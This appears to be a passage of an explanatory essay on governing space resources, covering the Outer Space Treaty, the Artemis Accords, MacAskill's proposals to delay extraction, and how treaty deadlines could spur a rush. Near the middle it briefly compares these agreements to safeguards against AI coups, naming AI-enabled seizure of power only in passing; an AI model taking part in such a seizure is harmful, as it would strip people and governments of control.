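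The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. As Marcuzzi and Terzi point out, the treaty has no enforcement mechanism and gives no international body jurisdiction over commercial disputes.

Countries also disagree about what counts as appropriation. A 2015 American law lets citizens sell the resources they extract in space. By mid-2026, 67 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles under which extraction is not national appropriation. China has promoted a rival framework around its planned lunar research station.

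The United States holds that a company can own the resources it extracts in space without owning the place they came from, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. This makes sense for a few tons of lunar ice, but not for a company that uses up a whole asteroid, because nothing is left for anyone else. Dismantling Mercury would permanently exclude other countries even if nobody claimed to own the planet. The Outer Space Treaty also lets a country withdraw with one year's notice, so it offers little protection against a country that is about to gain a large lead over others.

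### Agreeing before anyone goes

MacAskill wants to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. He suggests that countries could ban certain uses of space or require international approval for them. New space laws could prohibit travel beyond the solar system without an international agreement. Restrictions could also start only when a particular event occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) likewise lists avoiding premature lock-in among the field's aims.

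Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting, since a century hardly matters on a journey of a billion years. But a country that waited alone might lose everything it could have claimed. The leading country has the most reason to refuse to wait, because a delay gives its rivals time to catch up. It might accept a guaranteed share if it doubted its lead, or if even part of the solar system was more than it could use.

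As with safeguards against AI coups, an agreement is probably easiest to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead, but that is also when governments are least interested. MacAskill thinks they do not discuss these proposals seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next few decades.

Once companies take a proposed treaty seriously, a deadline could start the rush that the treaty was meant to prevent. Suppose an asteroid mine would be worth $10 billion if a company opened it in 2050, but only $1 billion if it rushed to open it in 2035. A treaty that bans new mines from 2036 but protects existing ones gives the company a reason to rush, because waiting would leave it with nothing. If the treaty treats old and new mines alike, opening early brings no special protection. Negotiators could also refuse to recognize claims made after talks begin.

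The ITU faces the same danger if it changes its rules. Hill asks whether it is time to review the filing process, but a review that spared existing filings would encourage everyone to file before the review ended.

A trigger based on the size of the space economy needs a careful definition for similar reasons. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the space economy at over $600 billion, already about half a percent of world output. Most of that comes from serving people on Earth, and MacAskill may have meant industry beyond Earth. If the definition is vague, companies can rush to expand before the trigger is reached while arguing that it is still far off.

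A ban on seizing resources would be easier to enforce within the solar system than beyond it. Early industry in space would be fragile, and Forethought expects other countries to be more willing to intervene if a seizure clearly broke international law. But they would have to act before the industry grew too strong. Outside the solar system, a single successful launch might be enough to break the ban, and no government could recall a probe that was not built to receive commands.

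Temporary rules for space might be easier to agree on than permanent ones. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which helped persuade governments outside the United States to join. But if temporary rules for space expired, countries could prepare in advance to seize resources as soon as they did. The rules could instead stay in force until countries agreed on replacements, though any country that liked the temporary rules could then block a permanent agreement.
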